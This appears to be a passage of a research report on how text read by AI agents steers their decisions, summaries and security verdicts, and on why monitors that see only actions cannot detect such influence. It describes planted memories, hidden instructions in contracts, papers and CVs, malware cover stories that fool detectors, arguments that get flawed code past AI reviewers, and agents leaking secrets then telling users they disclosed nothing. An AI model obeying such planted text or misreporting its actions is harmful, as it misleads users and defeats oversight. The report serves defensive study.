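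Even 21.4% is far below the 92% for the shop's badge. An agent may have good reason to trust a shop's endorsement more than a seller's boast. But the experiments also differ in what the agent had to weigh. If two products are otherwise the same, the agent can only weigh the sentence against the price, whereas eight different products give it other reasons to accept a higher price.

Not all of this influence is harmful. If 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some reason to prefer it, although the agent can't check the claim. Framing is harder to excuse. Buecheler and colleagues described one product by the share of buyers who keep it, nine in ten, and its rival by the share who return it, one in ten. The facts are identical, so an agent that pays extra because of the favourable wording gets its user nothing for the money. Yet that wording had one of the largest price equivalents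 in the study.

The models in these trials had to answer with a single word, so they might have done better if they had reasoned first. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested this on six more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sent 3,600 agents into a simulated grocery shop to choose one product from each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. Some agents saw a plain shop, some a default option, and some a cue about other people's choices. Half the settings used no reasoning, and the other half used a high level of it.

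Both cues swayed the agents. Reasoning weakened the effect of defaults, mainly in each company's larger model, but strengthened the effect of other people's choices, mainly in the smaller ones. The strengthening fits the earlier finding that reasoning made Qwen3 models more vulnerable to poisoned descriptions. Unlike a default, a product's popularity is a consideration a model can weigh when it reasons.

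Agents can also mistake confident wording for evidence. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports that agents misjudged 14.5% of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident. The wording made little difference for false claims, of which they misjudged 43.1% when hedged and 45.7% when confident. An agent choosing between suppliers may therefore pass over one for being honest about what it doesn't know.

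In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the deliberate use of such effects semantic manipulation, meaning text that leads an agent to the attacker's conclusion without any overt command. In their explanation, a model's output depends statistically on the wording in its context, so a page full of authoritative or emotional language makes the model more likely to write similar judgements. Filters built to detect hostile instructions can miss such a page because it contains none.

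Franklin has said that every type of trap in the paper has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. Much of the paper's evidence on slanted wording is indirect and comes from research on biases in language models rather than from attacks on working agents. But in one cited experiment, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) had agents read traumatic stories and then choose groceries on a budget. The agents picked less nutritious food, even though the stories gave no information about groceries.

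### Memories planted by real companies

The officer's story is hypothetical, but businesses do try to plant such memories. In the February report that tells the story, Microsoft says it reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts designed to store a promotional line in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor.

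The prompts were typically requests for the assistant to remember a website as a trusted source. The most aggressive ones stored a complete sales text in its memory, including product features and selling points. Companies need little skill to do this because ready-made software adds the buttons to a website. Its makers market it as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how often an assistant stored the line, or whether anyone later received a different recommendation because of it. The company says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. We also can't tell how common the practice is overall from fifty prompts in the email traffic that one company sees.

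If a planted memory works, the delay makes it hard to trace. The damage can also spread beyond the company that planted it. Microsoft points out that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust the comments strangers leave there.

Franklin and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the stored text looks innocent and does harm only when a particular later question leads the agent to retrieve it. They cite experiments by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which such attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time and left the agents' normal behaviour largely unchanged. Microsoft advises security teams to search emails and chat messages for the suspicious links, which makes sense because the links contain the planted instruction in plain words.

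### When an ordinary click reveals a secret

What an agent has read can also make an ordinary choice harmful, even if no text steers the agent towards that choice. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up their role in their trade union and tells it not to share personal details with other websites. Later in the session, the user asks it to register them for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without one. If the agent registers the user through the union, it reveals their union membership to the website, which they wanted to keep private.

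This example comes from *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which presents 100 tasks of this kind, built around 20 types of secret, such as the user's bank, occupation or health provider. The second website never requests the secret, contains no hostile instructions, and always offers a neutral option that completes the task equally well. In the union example, agents that had read the membership record chose the union in 90.3% of sessions. Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a secret clicked the option that matched it 61.1% of the time.

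Shahriar and colleagues define the leak in terms much like this report's definition of influence. If *S* is the secret, *O* the option the agent chooses and *V* everything else the website knows, information leaks when

P(*O* = *o* | *S* = *s*, *V* = *v*) ≠ P(*O* = *o* | *S* = *s*′, *V* = *v*)

for some option *o* and two possible secrets *s* and *s*′. The website can then learn about the secret from the choice alone. Not every matching click is the result of such a leak, because an agent might favour that option anyway. The researchers therefore also ran sessions in which the agent had not read the secret.

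In 18.1% of sessions, an agent wrote in its own notes that it must not share the secret, and it still gave the secret away in 56.7% of those sessions, so forgetfulness alone does not explain the leaks. In 34.5% of all sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

A monitor that checks the agent's actions would have trouble recognising the leak even if it had access to the user's request for privacy. Registering through a union is normal, and the click is the same whether or not the user belongs to one. The monitor would also need information about whether the user is a member.

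### When nobody is trying to influence the agent

Ordinary reading may also cause an agent's choices to drift. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control and abortion, had them read, and then asked the questions again. In the reading condition, the models received up to 80,000 words at a time from publications connected with political and historical figures. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. In the research condition, an agent looked for material on the topics itself and took notes.

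The researchers measured stated views by asking the model to support or oppose a statement. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task and a set of options that each implied a political stance. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for instance, suggests support for veganism. Some of the options were invented tools. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which stance each choice expressed. The table shows the percentage of stated views and of choices that changed.

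| Model | Stated views, after reading | Stated views, after research | Choices, after reading | Choices, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

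The models' stated views tended to move towards the text's leaning. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out mostly progressive and had further to move. Research changed stated views less than reading did. Geng and colleagues attribute this to research agents collecting short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. Debate had a much stronger effect than reading. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model.

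Asking a model for its views is also an unreliable way to check whether its behavior has drifted. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated views but 9.9% of its choices.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since models sample their answers. Choices changed nearly as often after research as after reading, although stated views changed much less. One would expect this pattern if much of the change in choices were random.

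GPT-5's stated views after reading show a similar pattern. Before reading, it gave a conservative answer to 21.6% of the questions. Conservative texts raised that share by a net 7.2 points and progressive texts lowered it by 1.4, an average shift of 4.3 points towards the text. Yet 13.5% of its answers changed. If the two sets of figures cover the same answers, about a third of the changes went against the text it had just read. Repeating the questions after a neutral text of the same length would show how many of the other changes were due to chance.

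Some of the change may also be ordinary learning. People give an agent documents so that it will take them into account, and an agent whose answers never changed in response would be useless for research. But political questions rarely have an agreed answer, so nobody can score a changed answer as an improvement or a mistake.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were learning from evidence in the texts. For ten of the survey questions, they blacked out the sentences in a text closest in meaning to the question. If evidence about gun control was changing the models' views on gun control, blacking out those sentences should have reduced the change. Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after reading the conservative texts in this smaller test, and still changed 90.0% with the 200 closest sentences blacked out. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figure fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, a difference of about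 three answers, since the test used three texts and ten questions on each side.

The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its information on the topic. The Grok result supports this, but it doesn't show that the model formed a new opinion. A reader can infer a lot from a long conservative book about what its author would think of gun control, even if the book never mentions it. The model may have answered to match the book's outlook, or may have inferred that a user who supplies such a book shares that outlook. It's also unclear how long the effect lasts, since the researchers asked their questions right after the model read the text.

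Little in these figures is clearly harmful, because nobody planted the texts to serve their own interests and some of the change is chance or legitimate learning. The worrying part is the influence that carries over into a task unrelated to the reading. If an agent summarises a political manifesto in the morning and picks a charity for the same user in the afternoon, the user has no reason to expect the manifesto to affect the donation.

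## How can text an agent reads corrupt a summary, a review or a verdict?

Many agents summarise contracts, review scientific papers or judge whether a program is malicious, rather than make choices for their users. This makes them obvious targets for text-to-text attacks, which change only what an agent writes.

Suppose the officer asks the assistant to summarise Relecloud's draft contract. Under clause 14, leaving within three years costs 40% of the remaining fees. The file also contains a request, in white type, that AI systems not mention the terms for leaving. The assistant writes a page about the price, the length of the contract, support and data storage. Every sentence is true, but the summary leaves out clause 14, and the officer signs the contract.

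If the agent had stated a false price, a monitor could have checked it against another record, but with an omission there is no statement to check. As the table shows, an honest agent might also write the same page about a contract with no penalty clause.

| The contract | What the agent writes | What a monitor sees in the answer alone | What it sees in the answer and contract together |
|---|---|---|---|
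| No penalty clause | Price, length, support, storage | An ordinary summary | Nothing important missing |
| Penalty clause, no planted text | Price, length, support, storage, penalty | An ordinary summary with a warning | Nothing important missing |
| Penalty clause and planted text | Price, length, support, storage | The same text as in the first row | Clause 14 is missing |

A monitor that receives only the answer has to treat the first and third rows alike, so it can flag the dangerous summary only if it also flags the honest one.

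A monitor that also has the contract can find clause 14 and detect that the summary leaves it out. It doesn't have to determine whether planted text or carelessness caused the omission, because the officer needs the warning either way. But a one-page summary of a long contract leaves out nearly everything, so the monitor must judge which omissions matter. If the monitor is itself a language model, the line in white type may mislead it too.

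### Instructions to reviewers of scientific papers

Scientists who review papers for journals and conferences often paste them into a language model, according to *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews. In 2025, some authors were found to have hidden instructions in their manuscripts asking the model for a favourable review. Some commentators justified this as "self-defense" against reviewers who leave their work to AI. The practice also exists outside science. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found 502 demands for positive reviews on 85 sites.

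The evidence that these instructions work is weaker than it first looks. *Publish to Perish* (2025) took hidden prompts from real preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and tested them on GPT-4o, using two papers and five repetitions. Without the prompts, GPT-4o gave the papers average scores of 8.3 and 8. With them, its reviews were still positive, but it ignored the request to leave out negative points, so the praise can't be attributed to the prompts.

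Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, ran a larger test with a thousand AI-written reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference. Very simple hidden prompts raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without hidden prompts, so for those models the prompts can have added at most five percentage points.

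Hidden text can have more effect when the reviewer starts out less generous. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a result in which hidden text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. However, the paper found that hidden prompts changed nothing when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured omissions more directly than averages and acceptance rates, which reveal little about them. A general request for a favourable review raised ratings only modestly and left the listed strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged. Instructions aimed at one part of the review had much larger effects. When the hidden text targeted the section on weaknesses, 30% of GPT-5-mini's reviews listed only one weakness, as did up to 81% of reviews by the older GPT-4o-mini. An instruction aimed at the rating led GPT-4o-mini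 to give nearly 57% of papers a 10.

A review that lists one weakness is harder for an editor to question than a perfect score, because an honest reviewer might write the same about a good paper. The editor would have to read the paper to find out what the review left out, and the review was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Reassuring words around unsafe code

Verdicts on software are easier to study than verdicts on papers, because a security flaw is either in the code or not, regardless of the surrounding text. Researchers can therefore keep the code fixed and change only that text.

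*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with a known flaw and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. The request either was neutral or, in the strongest of several variants, asserted that the code had no flaw of that type. The table gives the percentage of files that each model called vulnerable.

| Model | Flawed files, neutral request | Flawed files, reassuring request | Fixed files, neutral request | Fixed files, reassuring request |
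|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 3.6 | 96.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 8.5 | 68.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 53.8 | 95.2 | 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 79.4 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 71.2 |

The reassurance mainly made the models less willing to raise an alarm. GPT-4o-mini called nearly every file vulnerable under the neutral request and nearly every file safe after the reassurance. It could hardly tell vulnerable files from fixed ones either way, so it lost less ability to find flaws than it seems to have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got better at telling them apart, as the gap between how often it flagged vulnerable files and how often it flagged fixed ones grew from under 2 points to over 20. Some alarms about fixed files were also correct, because those files contained other bugs.

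In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with eight models. They varied what the models read about the code's author, the purpose of the review and the result of an earlier check. When told that the earlier check had marked the code as vulnerable rather than safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed functions, but also 32 points more of the sound ones. Models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without finding the flaw, so even a correct verdict may depend more on the surrounding text than on the code.

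An average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about as many flaws when code was attributed to a security expert as when it was attributed to a beginner. But it missed 12 flaws only under the expert attribution and 15 only under the beginner attribution. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite influences cancelling out, although random variation between runs could look much the same. Chance explains the results for GPT-5.2 less well, since it missed 23 flaws only under the beginner attribution and 5 only under the expert attribution. The mention of an expert seems to have made it more careful.

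An attacker who proposes a change to a program writes the description that accompanies it, but usually can't rewrite the request to the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether the description alone could fool two popular review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They put 33 old security flaws back into private copies of 20 real projects. The tools rejected 29 of the changes when the description only named the changed files.

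Stock claims, such as that an expert had written the code, persuaded a tool in only one of 264 tests, and that result did not recur in five repetitions. Sometimes they made the tool more suspicious. The researchers then had a language model argue for each change and revise its argument after every rejection. The tools accepted 15 of the 33 changes with the first version of the argument and 32 within ten revisions. In repeat reviews of the successful versions, Claude Code accepted the changes 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

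In one case, the reviewer gave full marks for security to a change that removed a check on what users may access. A monitor that received only this review would see a detailed, favourable analysis. When the researchers removed the description, the commit message and the comments, the tools again detected the flaws that this text had caused them to miss.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that comments falsely claiming code was safe had almost no effect on whether models found its flaws. He wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and gave them to eight models with and without such comments. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without the comments and 94% with them. None of the eight models showed a statistically significant change (*p* > 0.21 for each).

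This result is compatible with the successful attacks, although *Trusting the Tool* (2026) contrasts them. Thornton chose his comments in advance and did not adapt them to the model, so they resemble the stock claims that also failed against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. His programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary scanning software could detect each flaw, which may have left less doubt for a comment to exploit. This second explanation is incomplete, because the three open models in his test missed 28% to 47% of the flaws even without comments, and the comments did not fool them more often.

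Stock claims sometimes work. In a simulated review tool, Shahriar and colleagues suppressed up to 97% of detections by combining forged information about a change with an invented report from an earlier scan. The agents in the real tools could search the rest of the project and compare a claim with the code, which may be why they resisted simple claims better.

### Malware with a cover story

Attackers already try this on malware detectors. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found a customer's script with thousands of lines of comments in several languages telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. For its *Threat report* (2026), Cloudflare added such comments to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and showed them to seven models.

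Adding twenty comments to a file hardly changed how much malicious code the seven models detected on average, which was 68.0% without comments and 67.4% with them. In files under 100 kilobytes, detection rose from 94.1% to 99.0%, while in files over 3 megabytes it fell from 17.6% to 12.3%. The report's most striking figure, a fall from 67.3% to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, is misleading because comments make up such a small share mainly in very large files, where the models missed most of the malicious code even without comments.

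Individual models did react to the comments. Twenty comments lowered one of the weaker models from 90% to 67%, and a thousand raised another from 65% to 91%, presumably because so many assurances looked suspicious. A fair test of influence therefore has to compare each model's results on the same file with and without the text.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested a subtler text on 50 malicious Windows programs, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called 35 malicious. They added a passage to each program that never runs and does not change what the program does. The passage presented the program as a legitimate security product whose normal work would explain the suspicious features. Gemini then called 30 of the 35 harmless. Direct commands to change the verdict did not fool it on any of the same programs.

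The story worked less well when it didn't fit the evidence as closely. Much Windows malware records the screen or watches other programs, which security software also has good reasons to do. The researchers' Linux samples looked more like programs for hijacking household devices, and a similar story made Gemini call only 16 of 40 samples harmless.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a Windows program harmless. With the story in place, though, GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71.4% of the 35 programs a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 42.9%. Choi and colleagues selected the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, so these figures overstate the story's effect if either model would have given some of the milder verdicts without it.

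The models' stated confidence fell slightly even when their verdicts stayed the same. Among programs that GPT-5.5 Pro called malicious both times, its confidence dropped by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average drop for Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.019. Choi and colleagues point out that a monitor that records only verdicts would miss this change, but an analyst with a long queue might put off a case with lower stated confidence.

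Giving the monitor the source helps less with the malware file than it did with the contract. A careful comparison with the contract exposes the missing clause, but the malware file contains the false story, so it appears to support a verdict of "harmless". To check that verdict, the monitor needs evidence the attacker did not write. For example, it can check whether the program has a valid digital signature from the company that supposedly made it.

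### Job candidates and summaries

Job applicants can mislead an AI recruiter by giving it instructions or false evidence. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found both in CVs submitted to working hiring systems. Some hidden text contained instructions for assessing the candidate, while other hidden text listed skills or invented experience. If the model praises an invented skill, a monitor that compares its assessment with the file will find the skill in both. The trick can be detected only by comparing the file's full text with the text visible on the page.

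Applicants may be able to improve their ranking without lying. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text with no new qualifications. It reliably improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. When they differed more in quality, the text had less effect on average, but it sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. As with the nearly identical products in the shopping experiments, a small influence is enough to decide between similar candidates. An employer who reads only the final ranking would see a suitable candidate at the top.

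There is less evidence on slanted summaries. The peer-review paper *ChatGPT* describes earlier work in which one instruction hidden in an uploaded document could override a request for a summary. But in that case the model abandons its task, which is easier to notice than a summary that leaves out one clause.

Tests that check only an agent's actions can make an agent that summarises look safer than it is. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model on office tasks from AgentDojo, and the planted instructions succeeded in 0% of cases, even with no defence. In one run, the agent read a calendar entry containing an instruction to email a security code to a stranger, ignored it and correctly listed the day's appointments. The score counted only whether the agent carried out the planted action, so an instruction to leave out an appointment would have needed a different test. The experimenter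 would have to list beforehand the points a good summary of the document must contain, then count how many disappear when the planted text is present.

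## Why can a monitor that sees only actions miss a steered decision?

The officer's agent can make the same calls whether it compared the suppliers fairly or the planted memory determined its choice. In that case, any rule that uses only those calls and flags the steered run will also flag the honest one. A more sophisticated monitor wouldn't help, because it would see the same calls.

Even a complete record of the run, including the memory, would not show whether the planted line had changed the decision. Computer scientists discovered why long before language models existed, while working out how to keep secrets on shared computers.

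### Influence is a relation between runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted a precise way to state that one group of users has no effect on what another user sees. They modelled a computer as a machine that takes a sequence of commands from its users and shows each user some output. Let *w* be any such sequence, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*,

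output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *p*(*w*).

This is called noninterference. Suppose the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file do not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start. Then the system always reports to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done to it. SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the idea with providing a formal foundation for military systems with several levels of secrecy.

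The definition also applies to an agent. Here *G* is the strangers whose text reaches the context, and the output is the agent's decision. The strangers have no influence if the agent would always decide the same way with all their text deleted. Checking this for a given run requires comparing it with the same run without their text, which never took place.

A monitor cannot make that comparison. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break the rules. Firewalls work this way, as do most protections in operating systems. Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if each run can be judged by itself, without reference to other runs. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later may redeem a partial run that has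 failed. Access control meets these conditions, because a run fails as soon as someone attempts a forbidden operation, but a ban on influence does not.

To see why, consider two agents that choose between Relecloud and one rival. The table shows which runs are possible for each.

| Planted memory | Choice | Possible for the steady agent | Possible for the swayed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Relecloud | Yes | Yes |
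| Absent | Rival | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Relecloud | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Rival | Yes | No |

The steady agent can make either choice with or without the memory, while the swayed agent always picks Relecloud when the memory is there. Every run the swayed agent can produce is also one the steady agent can produce, so a monitor that accepts all of the steady agent's runs must accept all of the swayed agent's runs too, even if it reads the memory. The agents differ in a run that the swayed agent never produces, and checking its other runs one at a time can't reveal that. Schneider makes the same argument about the variables of a computer program.

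A monitor can still rule out influence by enforcing a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of a ban on sending any message after reading a file. A company could likewise forbid its agent to open any account after reading outside text. This would keep the planted memory from deciding who gets the account, but the agent could no longer do what the officer asked. Even a rule that permits no runs at all would rule out influence. Schneider's result therefore means that a monitor of single runs cannot enforce exactly the absence of influence. Schneider left open how much more a mechanism could do if it had information about alternative runs.

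Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named policies of this kind. An ordinary property sorts single runs into good and bad, while a hyperproperty sorts whole systems, each described by the set of all its possible runs. Noninterference is then the requirement that for every run *t*, the system has another run *t*′ with the secret inputs removed and the same public events. All the information-flow policies they examined are hyperproperties that no test of single runs can express. They don't claim this for information flow in general, because it has no universally accepted definition, but they believe that information flow is tied to "correlations between (not within) executions".

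Their second example is closer to how an agent behaves. A company promises that its system's mean response time over all runs will be less than one second. No single run can show whether the company kept that promise. Influence on an agent also has to be measured over many runs, because a model that samples its output rarely rules out any choice completely. With a real agent, the "No" in the table would become "less often". Both agents could then produce all four runs, so they would count as the same under a definition based on which runs are possible, even though they would produce those runs at different frequencies.

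### How much one decision can give away

If steered runs favour some actions, a monitor can at least flag those actions more often, but there is an exact limit to what this can achieve.

Let *H*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in an honest run and *S*(*a*) its probability in a steered run. The monitor flags some set *F* of actions. Its true-positive rate is the share of steered runs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest runs it flags. The difference between them is

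TPR − FPR = Σ [*S*(*a*) − *H*(*a*)], summed over the actions in *F*.

This sum is largest when *F* contains exactly the actions that are more likely in steered runs. Its largest value is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so for every monitor

TPR − FPR ≤ ½ Σ |*S*(*a*) − *H*(*a*)|, summed over all actions.

The limit also applies to a monitor that flags at random, because such a monitor is an average of monitors that are each subject to the limit. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that ignores its input scores 0.

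Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer's agent has narrowed its choice to two evenly matched suppliers. It picks Relecloud in 50% of honest runs and in 80% of runs with the planted memory. The limit is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A monitor that flags every choice of Relecloud reaches this limit, catching 80% of the steered runs and raising a false alarm on 50% of the honest ones. A more cautious monitor that flags one in ten of these choices catches 8% of the steered runs and raises false alarms on 5% of the honest ones. With only two options, the limit equals the memory's influence on the choice of Relecloud, so a weaker influence reduces the damage per decision and the limit on detection in the same proportion.

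False alarms matter even more when steering is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are steered, and that the agent picks Relecloud in 80 of these and in 4,950 of the 9,900 honest runs. Of the 5,030 runs in which the agent picks Relecloud, 80 are steered. Seeing that choice therefore raises the probability that a run was steered from 1% to about 1.6%.

The next table compares this with other cases. The last column gives the chance that a run containing the action is steered, again assuming that 1% of all runs are steered.

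| Action | Honest runs with it | Steered runs with it | Limit on TPR − FPR | Chance that a run with it is steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing Relecloud, strong influence | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 1.6% |
| Choosing Relecloud, weak influence | 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| Delivering a report, with only its wording steered | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Reading a private key unasked | 0.001% | 60% | 0.60 | 99.8% |

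If planted text changes only the wording of a report, the agent's calls have the same distribution in steered and honest runs, so a monitor that sees only those calls can do no better than guess. In contrast, honest runs almost never include the action involving the private key, so that action reveals a steered run.

Repeated decisions provide more evidence. Suppose a monitor can watch *n* comparable decisions that are either all honest or all steered, and that 5% is an acceptable error rate in both directions. If the agent picks Relecloud with probability *p* in honest runs and *q* in steered ones, the usual approximation is

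*n* ≈ [1.645 (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. For 50% against 80%, this gives about 25 decisions. The monitor would raise the alarm if at least 17 of the 25 went to Relecloud. The exact error rates are then 5.4% for false alarms and 4.7% for misses. For 50% against 55%, it takes about 1,080 decisions. The shift is one sixth as large, and the number of decisions needed is about 44 times as high.

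Even 25 decisions may be hard to collect, because a company doesn't choose a cloud supplier 25 times under the same conditions. The provider of the assistant could pool the decisions of many customers, but if only 1% of them have the planted memory, the overall share of choices for Relecloud rises from 50% to 50.3%. Detecting that would take about 300,000 decisions, and somebody would still have to rule out innocent explanations such as a price cut. Sorting the runs by whether the planted line was in the context would restore the full difference of 30 points, but a monitor that can do this is no longer looking only at actions.

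The limit on detection also depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the monitor receives. If a steered agent looks up fewer prices before choosing, the full sequence of calls distinguishes steered runs from unsteered ones better than the final choice does. An attacker who knows this has a reason to change only the final choice.

### What a rule on actions can stop

The private key is also the target in the first of the two attack patterns in *MINDGUARD*. A rule against touching private keys without the user's request stops the call in this attack, whether the cause was a poisoned tool description, a web page or a mistake. This contradicts the paper's argument that defences based on an agent's behaviour are "fundamentally ineffective" against tool poisoning because the poisoned tool never has to run.

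Wang and colleagues rely on such rules elsewhere in the paper. They leave out attacks in which the malicious tool itself runs, reasoning that ordinary permission systems readily detect them. The same systems can protect a key file, but someone has to write the rule in advance, and it protects only the files its author thought of.

In the second pattern, a requested email goes to the attacker's address. Even if the user never typed an address, a rule can restrict recipients to the company's address book. This stops an email to a stranger, but not one to the wrong colleague.

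*MINDGUARD* describes a case where a rule of this kind fails. CaMeL, a system in which a trusted model plans the whole task before the agent reads any outside content, can require that an email's recipient come from the user. However, the planner reads the tool descriptions along with the request, and if one of them is poisoned, the planner may write the attacker's address into the plan. CaMeL labels whatever the planner writes in the plan as coming from the user, so the check passes. This is a real vulnerability, but it comes from a wrong label. A monitor that searched the user's actual message for the address would not find it. Wang and colleagues base their argument on CaMeL's design and did not include CaMeL in their experimental comparison.

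*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that checks on actions stop attacks that use poisoned descriptions. It presents COBRA, a system that fixes in advance where an agent may send requests and with what arguments. On four published benchmarks, including MCPTox, COBRA's checks on web requests and tool calls blocked 1,259 of 1,312 attacks (96%). The same checks also verify that a tool's description is the one the user approved, which may account for part of the result.

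Wang and colleagues' claim is therefore true only of calls that would also have been acceptable in an honest run. These include some emails and, where the request leaves the choice of supplier open, the officer's trial account, but not the key.

Narisetty and colleagues, researchers at a security vendor, argue for controlling an agent's actions because prompt injection in an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem". Since nobody can rely on the model to refuse, they write, a fixed program outside it should decide what it may do, however persuasive the planted text is. They point to the poor record of defences that work on the text or on the model. When attackers adapted to twelve published defences, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can keep trying. In one test with coding agents, attacks on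 Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. A rule that forbids payments to unknown accounts gives the same result however many times an attacker tries.

They tested this with Progent, a program that checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments a task needs. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attacks' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack designed to mislead the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded in 2.6% of cases, though its reassuring wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. No one tested an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow, which is the kind that matters most for a steered choice. Narisetty and colleagues name this as their next study.

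### Authority and judgement

Permission checks can fail when a program acts for two parties at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the computer company Tymshare. The operating system let the compiler write files in its own directory so that the compiler could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, so the billing information was lost.

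The operating system had checked this action and found that the compiler was allowed to take it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Patching the rules made them steadily more complicated. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they required fourteen logical operators.

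Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users give the compiler a capability for their output file. They have none for the billing file, so they can't get the compiler to overwrite it. David C's advice to treat a language model as a "confusable deputy" refers to this problem, and capabilities can help an agent in the same way. If the officer's agent holds only a token for emailing two named colleagues, a stranger's web page can't make it email anyone else.

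But capabilities don't help with the choice of supplier. The officer authorized the agent to open an account with any of the suppliers, so an attacker can use the planted memory to steer it to Relecloud without needing any permission that the officer withheld.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows how much a rule on actions can guarantee, and with what trade-offs. Dongol considers noninterference too strict for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times gives private data to outsiders, as the user intended. Dongol instead proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also be made to leak.

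Suppose an email contains a planted command to send the user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. The assistant passes the test, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the calendar anyway. If the assistant also obeys a command to send a password-reset code, it fails, because no email can get the reference agent to send one.

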